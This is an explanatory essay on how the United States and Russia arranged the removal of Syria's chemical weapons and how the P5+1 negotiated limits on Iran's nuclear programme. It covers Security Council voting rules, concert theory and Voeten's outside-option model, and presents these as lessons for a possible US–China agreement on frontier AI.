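# Great-power cooperation on Syria's chemical weapons and Iran's nuclear programme, and its lessons for US–China agreement on AI

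## What is a great-power concert, and how does the Security Council enforce disarmament?

Between 2006 and 2015, the leading powers twice acted together to limit the weapons of a weaker state. The United States and Russia arranged the removal of Syria's chemical weapons, and six powers, including Russia and China, negotiated limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Both efforts involved the United Nations Security Council, the fifteen-member body that UN members have made primarily responsible for international peace and security.

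The governments that agreed on removing Syria's chemical weapons were far apart on the war itself. On 4 February 2012 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that would have demanded that all parties in Syria's civil war stop the violence, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012). They vetoed another draft on Syria that July. In May 2014, while the chemical weapons were still being removed, they vetoed a third, which would have referred Syria to the International Criminal Court. The vote was thirteen to two, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council Veto*.

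The Syrian case began with a chemical attack on a Damascus suburb on 21 August 2013, after which President Obama threatened to use force. The United States and Russia agreed on a disarmament plan in Geneva on 14 September, and the Council unanimously endorsed it on 27 September in Resolution 2118. William Hague, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that this was its first resolution on Syria in 17 months (UN Security Council, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2013). The last of the chemical material that Syria had declared left the country by 23 June 2014, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Statement on the complete removal of declared chemical weapons materials* (2014). (The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention.) Chemical attacks in Syria nevertheless continued.

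The Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, or P5) and Germany negotiated with Iran as the P5+1 from 2006 to July 2015. The talks produced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Russia stayed in the talks after annexing Crimea in March 2014. Dina Esfandiary and Ariane Tabatabai, writing for the political-science site Good Authority as the negotiations closed, found an "impressive degree of unity" among the six powers despite their diverging interests. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025.

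### What counts as a concert

In a concert, rival great powers consult each other, respect each other's main interests and act jointly on selected problems. They may still compete over everything else.

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *From Balance to Concert* (1985) how a concert differs from ordinary international politics. In a concert, states compete less hard than they could. They don't exploit one another's temporary weaknesses, and they expect the same in return. In a balance of power, states also show restraint, but they do so because others would block them if they went further. The two may look alike from outside for a time, since no state overreaches in either.

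The members of an alliance combine against somebody, whereas a concert brings rival powers into one arrangement. According to Humphreys (2017), in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, a concert aims at understandings about great-power privileges and duties that all its members can accept. A concert also differs from what scholars call a security community, whose members no longer consider war with one another possible.

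A concert differs from a passing coincidence of interests in that at least one power forgoes an advantage to keep the joint position. When interests merely coincide, each government pursues what it wants without giving anything up, and cooperation ends when either changes its mind. Motives are difficult to observe, but Jervis identified three observable procedures that made exploitation harder after 1815: frequent meetings, formal pledges to seek no separate gain, and joint negotiation with third parties. Joint negotiation put more pressure on the weaker state. It also let each great power see that the others were not striking private bargains, which Jervis considered at least as important.

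Jervis explained the conditions for such restraint with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Let T be the payoff for exploiting a partner who cooperates, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual conflict and S the payoff for being exploited, so that T > R > P > S. Cooperation is more likely when cheating gains little (T − R is small), being cheated is only slightly worse than open conflict (P − S is small), and open conflict is much worse than cooperation (R − P is large). It is also more likely when each side can quickly detect and answer cheating, because neither can then enjoy T for long and the choice is in effect between R and P. Jervis thought a high level of cooperation was harder to maintain when there were only two major powers, because no other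 power could do much to help a state that its partner had betrayed, as others could in a larger group.

Neither the Syrian nor the Iranian case was a concert by Jervis's strict test. Jervis counted only three concerts in modern history (1815 to 1854, 1919 to 1920, and 1945 to 1946) and doubted whether the last two came into existence. He held that concerts form only after a major war against a state that sought to dominate the others, and no such war had recently ended in 2013. Humphreys objects that Jervis based his definition on one example, Europe after 1815, and so appears to rule out in advance any concert that states might build to avoid a great war.

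Humphreys's alternative is an "ideal type", the sociologist Max Weber's term for a deliberately simplified model with which real cases can be compared. An ideal-typical concert is an institution through which great powers that recognise each other's status keep order in a world without a common government. Its purpose is to make war among them rarer and less severe, and it accommodates competing interests without ruling out competition. This model is more useful for the present cases, but its drawback is that many bargains between large states will resemble it in some respect. The cases also fit it only partly, because the powers' immediate purpose in 2013 and 2015 was to disarm or constrain a third state rather than to regulate war among themselves. They engaged in concert-like cooperation on two selected problems while their relationship remained otherwise competitive.

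### The Security Council as a concert

David Bosco argued in *Assessing the UN Security Council* (2014) that the Council has two functions that observers tend to confuse. Its governance function is to solve problems such as civil wars and the spread of weapons. Its concert function is to help manage relations among the permanent members. In the Carnegie Council talk *Five to Rule Them All* (2009), Bosco gave the Security Council a failing grade for governance and a much better one for the concert function.

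On this view, some Council habits that look like failures of governance are useful. Delay is maddening when people are dying, but it slows a crisis between nuclear powers. Ambiguous wording lets two governments accept the same text and explain it differently at home, even though it leaves a peacekeeping commander unsure of the orders. Bosco also argued that the permanent members treat each other more carefully than other states because at any moment they need each other's votes on half a dozen or more issues.

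The evidence for that last claim is weak. Bosco counted the official trips of US secretaries of state since 1990 and found that they had made twice as many visits to the other permanent members as to India, Brazil, Germany and Japan. Bosco conceded that this was only suggestive. Britain and France are close US allies, and secretaries of state would visit Russia and China even if there were no Security Council.

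According to Crisis Group's *The UN Security Council in the New Era of Great Power Competition* (2024), Russia and the Western powers argued furiously over Ukraine after the invasion of February 2022, but for more than a year they still compromised, grudgingly, on most other Council matters. From the middle of 2023, Russia became less willing to compromise. Carla Monteleone, who studied the Council from 2010 to 2025, found that it takes on elements of a concert when confrontation peaks. The two findings are compatible, but Russia's shift suggests that the habit of compromise does not sustain itself.

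### Nine votes and no veto

Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, a substantive decision of the Council needs nine votes out of fifteen, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, this means that any of the five permanent members can veto a draft by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains that they cannot be vetoed.

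A permanent member that wants to block a resolution has to vote against it, even though "concurring votes", read literally, would seem to require a yes from all five. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) traces this practice to April 1946, when the Soviet representative abstained on a resolution about Spain and remarked that a vote against would have made its adoption impossible. Dozens of similar cases followed, and the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971. In January 2020 the Council renewed aid deliveries into Syria with four of the five permanent members abstaining.

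A great power can therefore abstain to let a measure pass without endorsing it or having to defend it to a friendly government that will suffer from it. Crisis Group describes the frequent abstentions of recent years as a minimal and ill-tempered form of cooperation that weakens the political credibility of the resolutions.

A permanent member can also block a text without a vote. Since the late 1970s, Council members have done most of their bargaining in a private consultation room. Bosco observed that when a permanent member says there that it cannot accept a text, the others either redraft it or drop it. Van Schaack (2020), in *Imagining justice for Syria*, calls this the "pocket veto".

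Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. This requirement does not apply to coercive measures, so a permanent member may veto enforcement against itself, including measures to make it disarm.

### What Chapter VII adds

Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so a decision can bind a state even when it carries no penalty. Chapter VII also lets the Council coerce states. The Council must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, including a complete or partial halt to trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations. If it considers such measures inadequate, Article 42 allows it to use air,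 sea or land forces. Libya and Bosnia both asked the International Court of Justice to find that the Council had exceeded its authority, but according to Bosco the court did not want to review the Council's actions, which leaves disagreement among the Council's own members as the effective limit on its power.

Resolution 2118's demands bound Syria at once, but any penalty would need a further Council decision, which Russia could veto. On the night the Council adopted the resolution, Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that it did not fall under Chapter VII and permitted no automatic coercion. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said that it was legally binding and that the Council would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply. Both statements were defensible. This is the kind of ambiguity that Bosco had in mind.

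### The three steps of enforcement

To enforce a disarmament rule, states must establish that someone has violated it, decide how to respond, and bear the burden of responding. A single permanent member has more power over some of these steps than others.

Establishing a violation takes inspectors with access and a mandate. The OPCW works under its own treaty, where there is no veto. Van Schaack notes that it, the UN General Assembly and the UN Human Rights Council all took up work on Syria that the Security Council could not do. When investigators depend on the Council for their mandate, one permanent member can end their work by blocking its renewal. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which assigned responsibility for chemical attacks in Syria, ended this way, as did the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which Russia blocked in 2024. A permanent member can also leave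 the inspectors in place and dispute their findings. Lavrov said in 2013 that any violation by Syria would have to be "100 per cent proved", a standard that few investigations in a war zone could meet.

At the second step, when the Council decides on a response, any permanent member can block action with a veto. Van Schaack counted fourteen Russian vetoes over Syria by 2020, often joined by China, and concluded that they had ruled out any serious coercive measure against the Syrian government. But a veto stops only the Council, and a state may still have an outside option, something it can do alone if negotiation fails. It could impose its own sanctions or use force without a mandate, as NATO did over Kosovo in 1999. A permanent member that blocks a joint response therefore has to consider whether it would prefer a unilateral response to the joint one.

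Member states must then bear the costs of enforcement. The drafters of the Charter expected them to make armed forces available to the Council under special agreements, but no state has concluded one, so the Council depends on volunteers. In Syria, the costs included removing some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of the declared stockpile, about 75 cylinders of hydrogen fluoride, went to a commercial plant in Texas, according to The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'*. In Iran's case, the main cost was lost trade. Esfandiary and Tabatabai reported that European officials felt they had paid heavily for sanctions that Washington had pressed on them, and that European companies would resist a second round. The Charter gives states that lose trade through sanctions little more than a right to consult the Council about their difficulties.

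The Council doesn't vote at this last stage, so no member can use a veto. But a major trading partner of the target, whether or not it is a permanent member, can do comparable damage by applying sanctions loosely. This usually weakens enforcement without stopping it, unless that partner buys most of the target's exports.

Syria and Iran are both cases of third-state enforcement, in which great powers make a weaker state outside their group obey a rule. A US–China agreement on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) would also require mutual restraint, because the two countries would be limiting their own technology. Each could veto any Security Council measure against itself, and if one cheated, there would be no third power of similar weight to support the other.

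## How did the United States and Russia agree to remove Syria's chemical weapons?

The agreement took 37 days, from the chemical attack of 21 August 2013 to the Security Council's vote on 27 September. It was quick partly because American and Russian experts had already discussed Syria's chemical weapons several times, though neither government had planned a joint operation to remove them.

### From the attack to the offer

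Between two and five in the morning on 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit opposition-held parts of Ghouta, a district on the edge of Damascus. *Eliminating Syria's Chemical Weapons* (Mauroni, 2017) reports estimates of 300 to 1,400 dead. UN inspectors, who were already in Damascus investigating earlier allegations, confirmed that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker. The American, British and French governments blamed the Syrian army, and Russia blamed the rebels.

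Obama had warned in August 2012 that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". His administration now planned missile and air strikes with France, but on 31 August he announced that he would first ask Congress to authorise them. The British House of Commons had just refused to support military action. According to The Century Foundation's *Red Line Redux*, the White House also worried that strong strikes might leave the United States responsible for whatever followed in Syria and endanger its secret nuclear talks with Iran.

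On 9 September Kerry said the United States could forgo strikes if Assad gave up all his chemical weapons, but added that Assad would not do it. Lavrov replied that Russia might be able to persuade him, as Countryman (2023) recalls in *The Right People and the Right Question*. Tom Countryman, then the assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, became one of the American negotiators.

Kerry's remark sounded offhand, but Zanders and Trapp, in *Ridding Syria of Chemical Weapons*, thought that Washington and Moscow might have arranged it beforehand. William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, told Hanna Notte for her Oxford thesis, *Russian-American Cooperation in the Middle East* (2017), that there was "no concrete notion" of cooperating with Russia on 31 August, the day Obama turned to Congress. If he remembered correctly, there was no plan before then, but the two foreign ministers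 could still have discussed one in the nine days before Kerry's remark.

### The earlier expert talks

Before the attack, the two countries' national security councils had held expert meetings on what to do with Syria's chemical weapons once the war ended. In the State Department's *Background Briefing in Geneva* (2013), a senior American official put the number of meetings at about five, while Countryman remembers two or three. The meetings produced a list of the necessary tasks, known as the "universal matrix", which the September framework named as the basis for an actionable plan. Bleek and Kramer, who studied the American preparations, considered the matrix far too generic to have guided the operation.

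Notte concludes that the talks helped the two sides to work quickly once they had decided to cooperate, but did not bring about that decision. Before the attack, Senator Richard Lugar had proposed that the two countries eliminate Syria's stockpile together. Lugar had helped to found Cooperative Threat Reduction, the programme under which the United States paid to secure and destroy former Soviet weapons. Russian officials rejected his proposal, saying that Syria did not belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons.

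The Pentagon had meanwhile prepared on its own by building a transportable plant, the Field Deployable Hydrolysis System, which breaks down chemical agents by mixing them with water and other reagents. It first demonstrated the system in June 2013, two months before the attack on Ghouta.

### Three days in Geneva

Kerry and Lavrov met in Geneva from 12 to 14 September. Their staffs had arranged the meeting in 24 hours, and neither side brought a full plan. The Russian ambassador in Washington had handed over two pages of ideas, which the Americans found useful. The delegations split into two working groups, one on the legal steps at the UN and the OPCW and the other on how to move and destroy the chemicals.

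The Americans began by sharing their intelligence on the stockpile. They expected the Russians, who knew Syria's armed forces much better, to have their own figures, but the Russians had little to add and accepted the American estimate. According to the State Department briefing, this was about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, the chemicals used to make them. The two sides did not agree on where the weapons were. The United States believed that at least 45 sites had some connection with the programme, but the negotiators did not go over the locations together on a map. The two sides also set aside the question of who had attacked Ghouta, since each knew the other's view.

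In the physical working group, the Americans suggested destroying the chemicals in Russia, which had plants to destroy its own Cold War stockpile. The Russians answered that their law forbade importing chemical weapons. The Americans then described their transportable plant and persuaded the Russian experts, who were sceptical at first, that it would work. No one yet knew where it would operate.

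Countryman, who chaired this group for the American side, asked each side's logistics specialist how fast the job could be done with every available resource. The American said six months and the Russian said twelve, so he proposed nine. He later described the deadline as "exactly on the borderline of being technically feasible and utterly insane", Mauroni reports.

American participants told Notte that the two sides quickly agreed on everything except the timetable, the reference to Chapter VII and whether Syria could convert its production facilities into aircraft hangars. Russia would also have liked the text to mention a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which would have involved Israel, but the Americans thought this inappropriate.

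No Syrian took part in the talks. American officials said they were not negotiating with Damascus and had received no private assurance from it. Assad had demanded on Russian television that the United States stop threatening force and stop arming the opposition, but the United States agreed to neither. Even so, Syria told the UN on 12 September that it would join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and deposited the formal document on 14 September, the day Kerry and Lavrov announced their framework. Zanders and Trapp took this timing as the best sign that Syria had been a silent partner in the deal.

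### What Syria had to do

The framework set out the two governments' intentions but could not bind Syria. Churkin and Power (2013), the two countries' UN ambassadors, circulated it in their *Letter dated 19 September 2013 from the Permanent Representatives*. Russia and the United States had also submitted it to the OPCW as a joint paper, *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council turned it into a decision on 27 September, and the Security Council endorsed that decision a few hours later, according to Horner's *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms*. The other Security Council members had little part in developing the text. Guatemala's foreign minister said he had joined the consensus but would have preferred a greater role, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons*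 (2013).

Syria had to destroy its production, mixing and filling equipment by 1 November and eliminate everything else in the first half of 2014. The equipment came first because Syria stored the ingredients of its sarin separately and combined them shortly before use. Inspectors could therefore disable the weapons fairly simply by having the mixing machines and empty munitions destroyed, long before anyone disposed of the chemicals.

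The inspection rights went further than the Convention's usual procedures. Syria had to give inspectors "immediate and unfettered access" to all sites and to anyone the OPCW wanted to interview. Any member state could also name a suspicious site that Syria had not declared. OPCW staff then had to inspect it as soon as possible, unless consultations resolved the matter or the Director-General judged the request unwarranted. Other governments could not vote to stop an inspection. The Executive Council added that its decision set no precedent.

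Removing the chemicals from Syria raised a legal problem, because the Convention forbids states from transferring chemical weapons to each other. The Security Council therefore authorised states to acquire, transport and destroy the Syrian stocks. Zanders and Trapp attribute the Council's power to do this partly to Article 103 of the UN Charter, which puts members' duties under the Charter above those under other treaties.

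The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2118* (2013) determined in its first paragraph that the use of chemical weapons anywhere is a threat to international peace and security. Several members remarked that the Council had never said this before. The wording matches the finding that Article 39 of the UN Charter requires before the Council may coerce a state. But the resolution did not cite Article 39 or include the phrase "acting under Chapter VII", which the Council usually uses to introduce coercive measures.

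The resolution also avoided blaming the Syrian government for Ghouta. The Council condemned the attack without naming an attacker and threatened measures over chemical weapons use "by anyone" in Syria. It ordered the government not to use or keep chemical weapons and declared that no other party in Syria should do so. Russia could therefore vote for the resolution while still blaming the rebels for the attack.

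The Council also endorsed the Geneva Communiqué of June 2012, a plan to end the war through a transitional government with full executive powers, formed "on the basis of mutual consent". American officials held that such a government could not include Assad. Russia could point out that mutual consent required Assad's side to agree.

### A reference to Chapter VII without a trigger

Washington wanted the text to provide for punishment if Syria broke its obligations. Notte reports that American officials insisted Chapter VII "has to be in there, or the deal is off". Russia objected because it had abstained in 2011 when the Council authorised force in Libya, and the intervention had then helped to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi.

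In the Geneva framework, the two governments agreed that, in the event of non-compliance, the Council "should impose measures under Chapter VII". A reporter at the American briefing recalled that Lavrov had corrected Kerry over the word "should" at their press conference. The wording looked firmer two weeks later in paragraph 21 of the resolution, where the Council "decides", in the event of non-compliance, "to impose measures under Chapter VII".

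The paragraph nevertheless imposes no penalty automatically. The Council did not specify the measures, which could be anything from a travel ban to air strikes, or say who would establish that Syria had failed to comply, or set a date by which it would respond. Punishing Syria would therefore have required a second resolution, which Russia could veto. A self-executing clause would have named a penalty and the event that would trigger it. Russia had refused any such clause, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Syria resolution at UN*.

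Each government then described the resolution in terms that suited its own public. Kerry and Lavrov contradicted each other in the Council chamber. Lavrov also contradicted himself, telling the Council that it would stand ready to act under Chapter VII, but telling Russian state television that the resolution excluded force and any implication of Chapter VII. The Russian media left out his statement to the Council, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Sees Victory in UN Syria Resolution*. The Republican senators John McCain and Lindsey Graham complained that the text had no meaningful enforcement mechanism, and a senior Russian parliamentarian cited McCain's discontent as proof of Russia's success.

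Lavrov overstated the case on television, since paragraph 21 mentions Chapter VII by name. But the Russian reading of what would follow a violation was closer to the text than Kerry's promise of Chapter VII measures. The Americans had accepted weak enforcement in exchange for binding obligations and wide inspection rights.

### Why Russia cooperated

Notte returned to the case in a 2020 article based on interviews with American, Russian, UN and OPCW officials. She treats the credible threat of force against Syria as the main cause of the agreement, but not the only one. A Russian diplomat told her that the Assad government "had a gun to its head". Officials and scholars still dispute whether the threat was decisive.

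She also points to the two countries' experience of working together under Cooperative Threat Reduction. Their experts had spent years dismantling weapons in Russia, including chemical weapons, and American money had helped build some of the Russian destruction plants. In the Stanley Center's *Reducing the Problem*, Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, also credits relationships from those years. This shared experience helps explain how quickly the experts worked, but not why Russia agreed in September 2013, because the two countries already had it when Russia turned Lugar down.

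The form of the agreement also mattered, because it combined coercion with a treaty that Syria had joined by its own formal decision. Jean Pascal Zanders, a specialist in chemical disarmament, called this combination "hybrid" in The Trench's *Hybrid disarmament framework and slowdowns*. Russia had wanted the OPCW rather than the UN to lead, so that Syria's duties would appear to come from its own consent. *The Syrian chemical weapons disarmament process in context* (Makdisi and Hindawi, 2017) found that the arrangement let Western governments say they had forced Syria to disarm, while Russia and Syria could say it had chosen to.

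Notte's other drivers are harder to weigh. She lists good relations between senior officials, but accounts of working-level relations differ. Countryman had not met most of the Russians he dealt with, whereas another American official said that her colleagues knew many of them. The evidence on status is better. Notte finds that Russia wanted recognition as an equal, and Countryman describes giving the Russians every chance to feel that they were negotiating as equals, even when the Americans plainly knew the subject better.

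Finally, Russian officials hoped that cooperation would lead to a new round of Syrian peace talks, known as Geneva II, and improve relations with Washington, which had deteriorated since 2012. In her thesis, Notte found little evidence that Russia had demanded a concession on another matter in exchange for its consent. Russia seems to have hoped for general goodwill rather than a particular reward.

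The evidence is firmer on what the two governments disputed than on what Russia's leaders privately wanted. Notte's Russian interviewees all spoke anonymously between 2015 and 2019, after relations with the West had collapsed. Some claims about Russian motives come from Americans. Burns and others sensed that the Ghouta attack had shocked their Russian counterparts, but the Russians Notte interviewed rejected the allegation that Assad's forces had carried it out.

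### Getting the chemicals out

Syria declared 1,308 tonnes of chemicals, according to OPCW figures in *Syrian Chemical Weapons Destruction* (Walker, 2014). The largest item was about 580 tonnes of DF, an ingredient of sarin. Syria also declared about 20 tonnes of mustard agent and 1,230 empty munitions, but no ready-made sarin. Only the early steps of the removal went largely to plan.

| Step | Deadline | What happened |
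|---|---|---|
| Syria provides a first list of its weapons | 21 September 2013 | Syria provided it on 19 September |
| Syria, the UN and the OPCW agree on the mission's legal status | 1 November 2013 | They signed on 6 February 2014 |
| The most dangerous chemicals leave Syria | 31 December 2013 | The first shipment left on 7 January 2014 |
| The other chemicals due for removal leave Syria | 5 February 2014 | The 19th and last shipment left on 23 June 2014 |
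| Destruction is complete | 30 June 2014 | About 98 per cent of the chemicals were gone by 20 October 2014 |

The Syrian government blamed the delays on the danger of moving convoys through a war. Zanders accepted that the danger was real but thought Assad was also bargaining by asking for equipment and more time. Syria asked the OPCW to pay for the inspections, although the Convention requires the owner of chemical weapons to pay for disarmament.

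No country would host the transportable plant. Albania considered it but withdrew within weeks. The Pentagon therefore installed two of the plant's units on an American cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*. The ship carried American military personnel and could not enter Syrian waters, so a Danish and a Norwegian freighter collected the chemicals at the port of Latakia. The Danish ship transferred about 600 tonnes to the *Cape Ray* in the Italian port of Gioia Tauro at the start of July. The crew neutralised these chemicals at sea in 42 days, finishing on 17 August. This left more than 6,000 tonnes of liquid waste for plants in Germany and Finland to burn. Companies in Britain, Finland and the United States destroyed most of the remaining chemicals.

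The United States provided most of the money. Mauroni cites an estimate of up to $400–500 million for the whole operation, including $150 million from the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction budget. The European Union gave about $25 million, and Canada and Japan also contributed. Russia sent more than 130 armoured trucks and personnel carriers to move the chemicals overland. Danish, Norwegian, Russian and Chinese warships guarded the freighters.

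### The escort that NATO abandoned

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, while the weapons were still being removed. Early that year, as the United States was arranging protection for the *Cape Ray*, officials had discussed a joint NATO–Russia mission to protect the ship. NATO did not need Russian ships and meant the invitation as a gesture of cooperation. It dropped the plan after the events in Crimea, and American officials told Notte that the Russians were disappointed.

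The shipments continued after the annexation. Syria had sent out about half of its chemicals by late March, and roughly half were still to go. This is a clear case of compartmentalisation, in which governments keep cooperation on one matter separate from conflict on another. NATO gave up the chiefly symbolic part of the cooperation, while the US and Russian governments kept the part that served their purposes in Syria. By then the ships, the money and the legal authority were in place, and stopping would have left hundreds of tonnes of chemicals in a war zone.

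### What only Russia could do

The United States could threaten Assad, pay for the operation and supply the technology, but it had no working relationship with his government. Russia armed that government and had protected it with vetoes in the UN Security Council. It could therefore offer Assad help in preventing American strikes and continued support in the Council in return for the stockpile. Iran also backed Assad, but it had no veto and could not have negotiated a Council resolution with Washington.

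Russia also had access inside Syria. It supplied vehicles for a route that Western troops could not have guarded without entering the war. According to Notte, the full extent of Russia's technical advice and equipment is unknown, so it may have done more. Countryman recalls that Russian officials sometimes argued Syria's case or made excuses for it, but kept pressing Syria to meet the deadlines.

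Russia used the same position to protect its client, Assad. It insisted on his sovereign role in the operation, rejected new allegations of chemical attacks and supplied him with more conventional arms. At the end of January 2014, with the removal far behind schedule, Kerry warned the Syrian government that it could face military punishment under the resolution. Russia rejected the warning almost immediately.

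## Did the threat of American force bring about the agreements?

The threat of American force was probably necessary for the Syrian agreement, but it could not have produced it alone. The prospect of a strike on Iran had some influence on Russia in 2009 and 2010, but there is little sign that it moved Russia or China towards further UN sanctions afterwards.

Russia had rejected a proposal to eliminate Syria's stockpile jointly, but it changed its position within three weeks of the attack on Ghouta, while the United States was preparing to strike. The timing suggests that the threat of force brought about the change. But Obama was losing support for strikes at home and abroad during those weeks, so it is not obvious why a weakening threat should have worked.

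### How an outside option changes a bargain

Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) models how a great power's ability to act without the Council changes what the other members will accept. In the model, three governments bargain over a policy on a line from 0 to 1. The superpower's ideal is 0 and the challenger's is 1. An ally's ideal, xA, and the status quo, xSQ, both lie between them. Each government's loss is the distance between the outcome and its ideal, and the Council can act only if all three agree.

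The superpower can also bypass the Council and impose its preferred policy, 0. It then loses cA by acting without the ally and cC by acting without the challenger. These losses represent what the others would have contributed, such as troops, money, bases or legitimacy.

The superpower loses cA + cC if it acts alone, and xSQ, the distance between its ideal and the status quo, if it does nothing. Its threat to act alone is therefore credible only if cA + cC is smaller than xSQ. Otherwise everyone can see that it would rather accept the status quo.

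If the threat is credible and the other two governments refuse a proposal, the outcome will be 0 rather than the status quo. The challenger would prefer anything above 0. The ally would prefer anything up to 2xA, because those outcomes are closer to its ideal than 0 is. The superpower accepts anything up to cA + cC, beyond which it would do better to act alone. The possible agreements therefore run from 0 to the smaller of cA + cC and 2xA.

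Where they settle within that range depends on who can better tolerate delay. The status quo continues while they talk, and the challenger prefers it to any agreement in the range. A patient challenger can therefore hold out for the highest outcome that the other two will accept. The superpower dislikes the delay, but if cA + cC is the upper limit, it would gain no more by acting alone than by agreeing to that limit.

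For example, let xSQ = 0.7, xA = 0.4, cA = 0.1 and cC = 0.3. The superpower loses 0.4 by acting alone and 0.7 under the status quo, so its threat is credible. The ally would accept anything up to 0.8. The possible agreements therefore run from 0 to 0.4, and the parties settle on 0.4. This leaves the challenger 0.6 from its ideal, compared with 0.3 under the status quo. It agrees because it would otherwise end up 1 away.

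Now let cA = 0.2 and cC = 0.6. Acting alone would give the superpower a loss of 0.8, more than its loss under the status quo, so its threat to do so is not credible. It could still act with the ally and bear only cC. But it would gain from this only if the two agreed on a policy below 0.1, and the ally prefers the status quo to any such policy. No joint policy makes both better off, so the status quo remains.

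| cA | cC | Cost of acting alone | Result when xSQ = 0.7 and xA = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Agreement at 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Agreement at 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | No agreement; the status quo stands |

When the threat costs more, as in the middle row, there is still an agreement, but it gives the superpower less. The ally's position can also affect the outcome. With the costs in the first row and xA = 0.1, the ally would reject any agreement above 0.2, because it would rather the superpower acted alone.

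### The threat in September 2013

In 2013 the United States was the superpower, Russia the challenger, and Britain and France the allies. Under the status quo, Assad kept his chemical weapons and went unpunished for using them.

The House of Commons deprived Obama of British support. Most other allies offered little, according to The Century Foundation: France promised aircraft and Turkey wanted a campaign lasting months, but the rest of NATO stayed out and the Arab League would not call for air strikes. In a Reuters poll of 24 August, 60 per cent of American voters opposed a strike and 9 per cent supported one. After Obama asked Congress to authorise a strike, the White House made fragile progress in the Senate, but the vote in the House of Representatives seemed impossible to win. Voeten's model has no term for opposition at home, but such opposition has a similar effect to a higher cost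 of acting.

France's readiness to attack Syria made an American strike easier. Al-Monitor's *French position on Syria attack* (2013) described France as arguably the most hawkish of the Western countries. IOL's *French were hours away from attacking Syria*, citing the magazine Nouvel Observateur, reported that Rafale jets were to hit the Syrian division in charge of chemical weapons at three in the morning. President François Hollande called them off on 31 August, hours before take-off, after Obama telephoned to say that he would go to Congress. France did not then strike alone, so its readiness did not amount to a separate threat. Lewis and Tertrais (2017), in *The Thick Red Line*, thought that the American policy, whether or not it was wise, was bungled in its execution and needlessly harmed relations with France.

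Robinson, Diehl and Pack write in *Crossing the Red Line* that a strike without a Council mandate would also have been unlawful under virtually any scenario. They argue that illegality weakens a threat in advance, because the target may doubt that the other side will break the law to carry it out. If that side does strike, condemnation may shift to it from the original offender. Obama later gave a similar reason for his reluctance, that Assad could have survived the strike and claimed that the United States had acted unlawfully. In the model this belongs to cC, since Russia could withhold the mandate.

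The model also assumes that the superpower gets exactly what it wants by acting alone. Air strikes on Syria could not have achieved that, since the Pentagon estimated that they would eliminate only 25 to 30 per cent of the chemical arsenal. If xF is the outcome that force would produce, the threat is credible only when xF + cA + cC is smaller than xSQ. With the costs in the first example, force would have to bring the outcome below 0.3 to be worth using. Obama intended to punish and deter Assad rather than disarm him, so the low figure did not make strikes pointless. But the agreement removed far more of the arsenal than bombing could have, whereas in Voeten's model a superpower facing a patient challenger typically gets an agreement worth no more to it than acting alone.

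### What Moscow believed

The threat had to convince the Russian government. On 9 September Kerry promised that American strikes would be "unbelievably small", but Notte found that Moscow feared they would force Assad from power, spread the conflict and weaken control over the chemicals. In an interview with Sierra Abukins for Middlebury, Jeffrey Knopf, a scholar of deterrence, traced this fear to Libya, where the intervention had gone beyond the limits that Washington promised. Moscow may therefore have taken the threat seriously partly because it did not believe American assurances that the strikes would be limited.

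Notte also considers whether worry about the stockpile alone could explain Russia's change of mind. Russian officials were already worried before August 2013, and their experts had discussed the problem with the Americans, but Moscow did not act until a strike seemed likely. This timing is the best evidence that the threat was necessary.

But Russia settled before Congress had voted. Had it waited, a defeat in the House might have ended the threat without any Russian concession. Russia may have thought that Obama would strike anyway, or after the next gas attack. It may also have seen that he would concede more for a way out while he still faced the vote. Kerry later said that Obama and Putin had already discussed the idea of a deal in St Petersburg, so Russia may have known that Obama was open to it.

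Russia also gained from the deal. Vyacheslav Nikonov, a senior member of the Russian parliament, called it a diplomatic success because it averted an American attack for as long as Syria was disarming (The Moscow Times, 2013). During that time, Washington had to work with Assad's government and in effect suspended its demand that he step down. In Voeten's model, the challenger accepts an agreement that it likes less than the status quo. Russia may have preferred this deal to the status quo, in which case the threat made possible a deal that Russia also wanted for other reasons.

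Resolution 2118 fits the model awkwardly in other ways too. It authorised no force, so the Council was not approving a version of what the United States had threatened to do alone. It also settled two separate questions, which cannot both be represented on the model's single line. The result was close to the American ideal on what happened to the weapons, but close to the Russian ideal on whether force would follow a violation.

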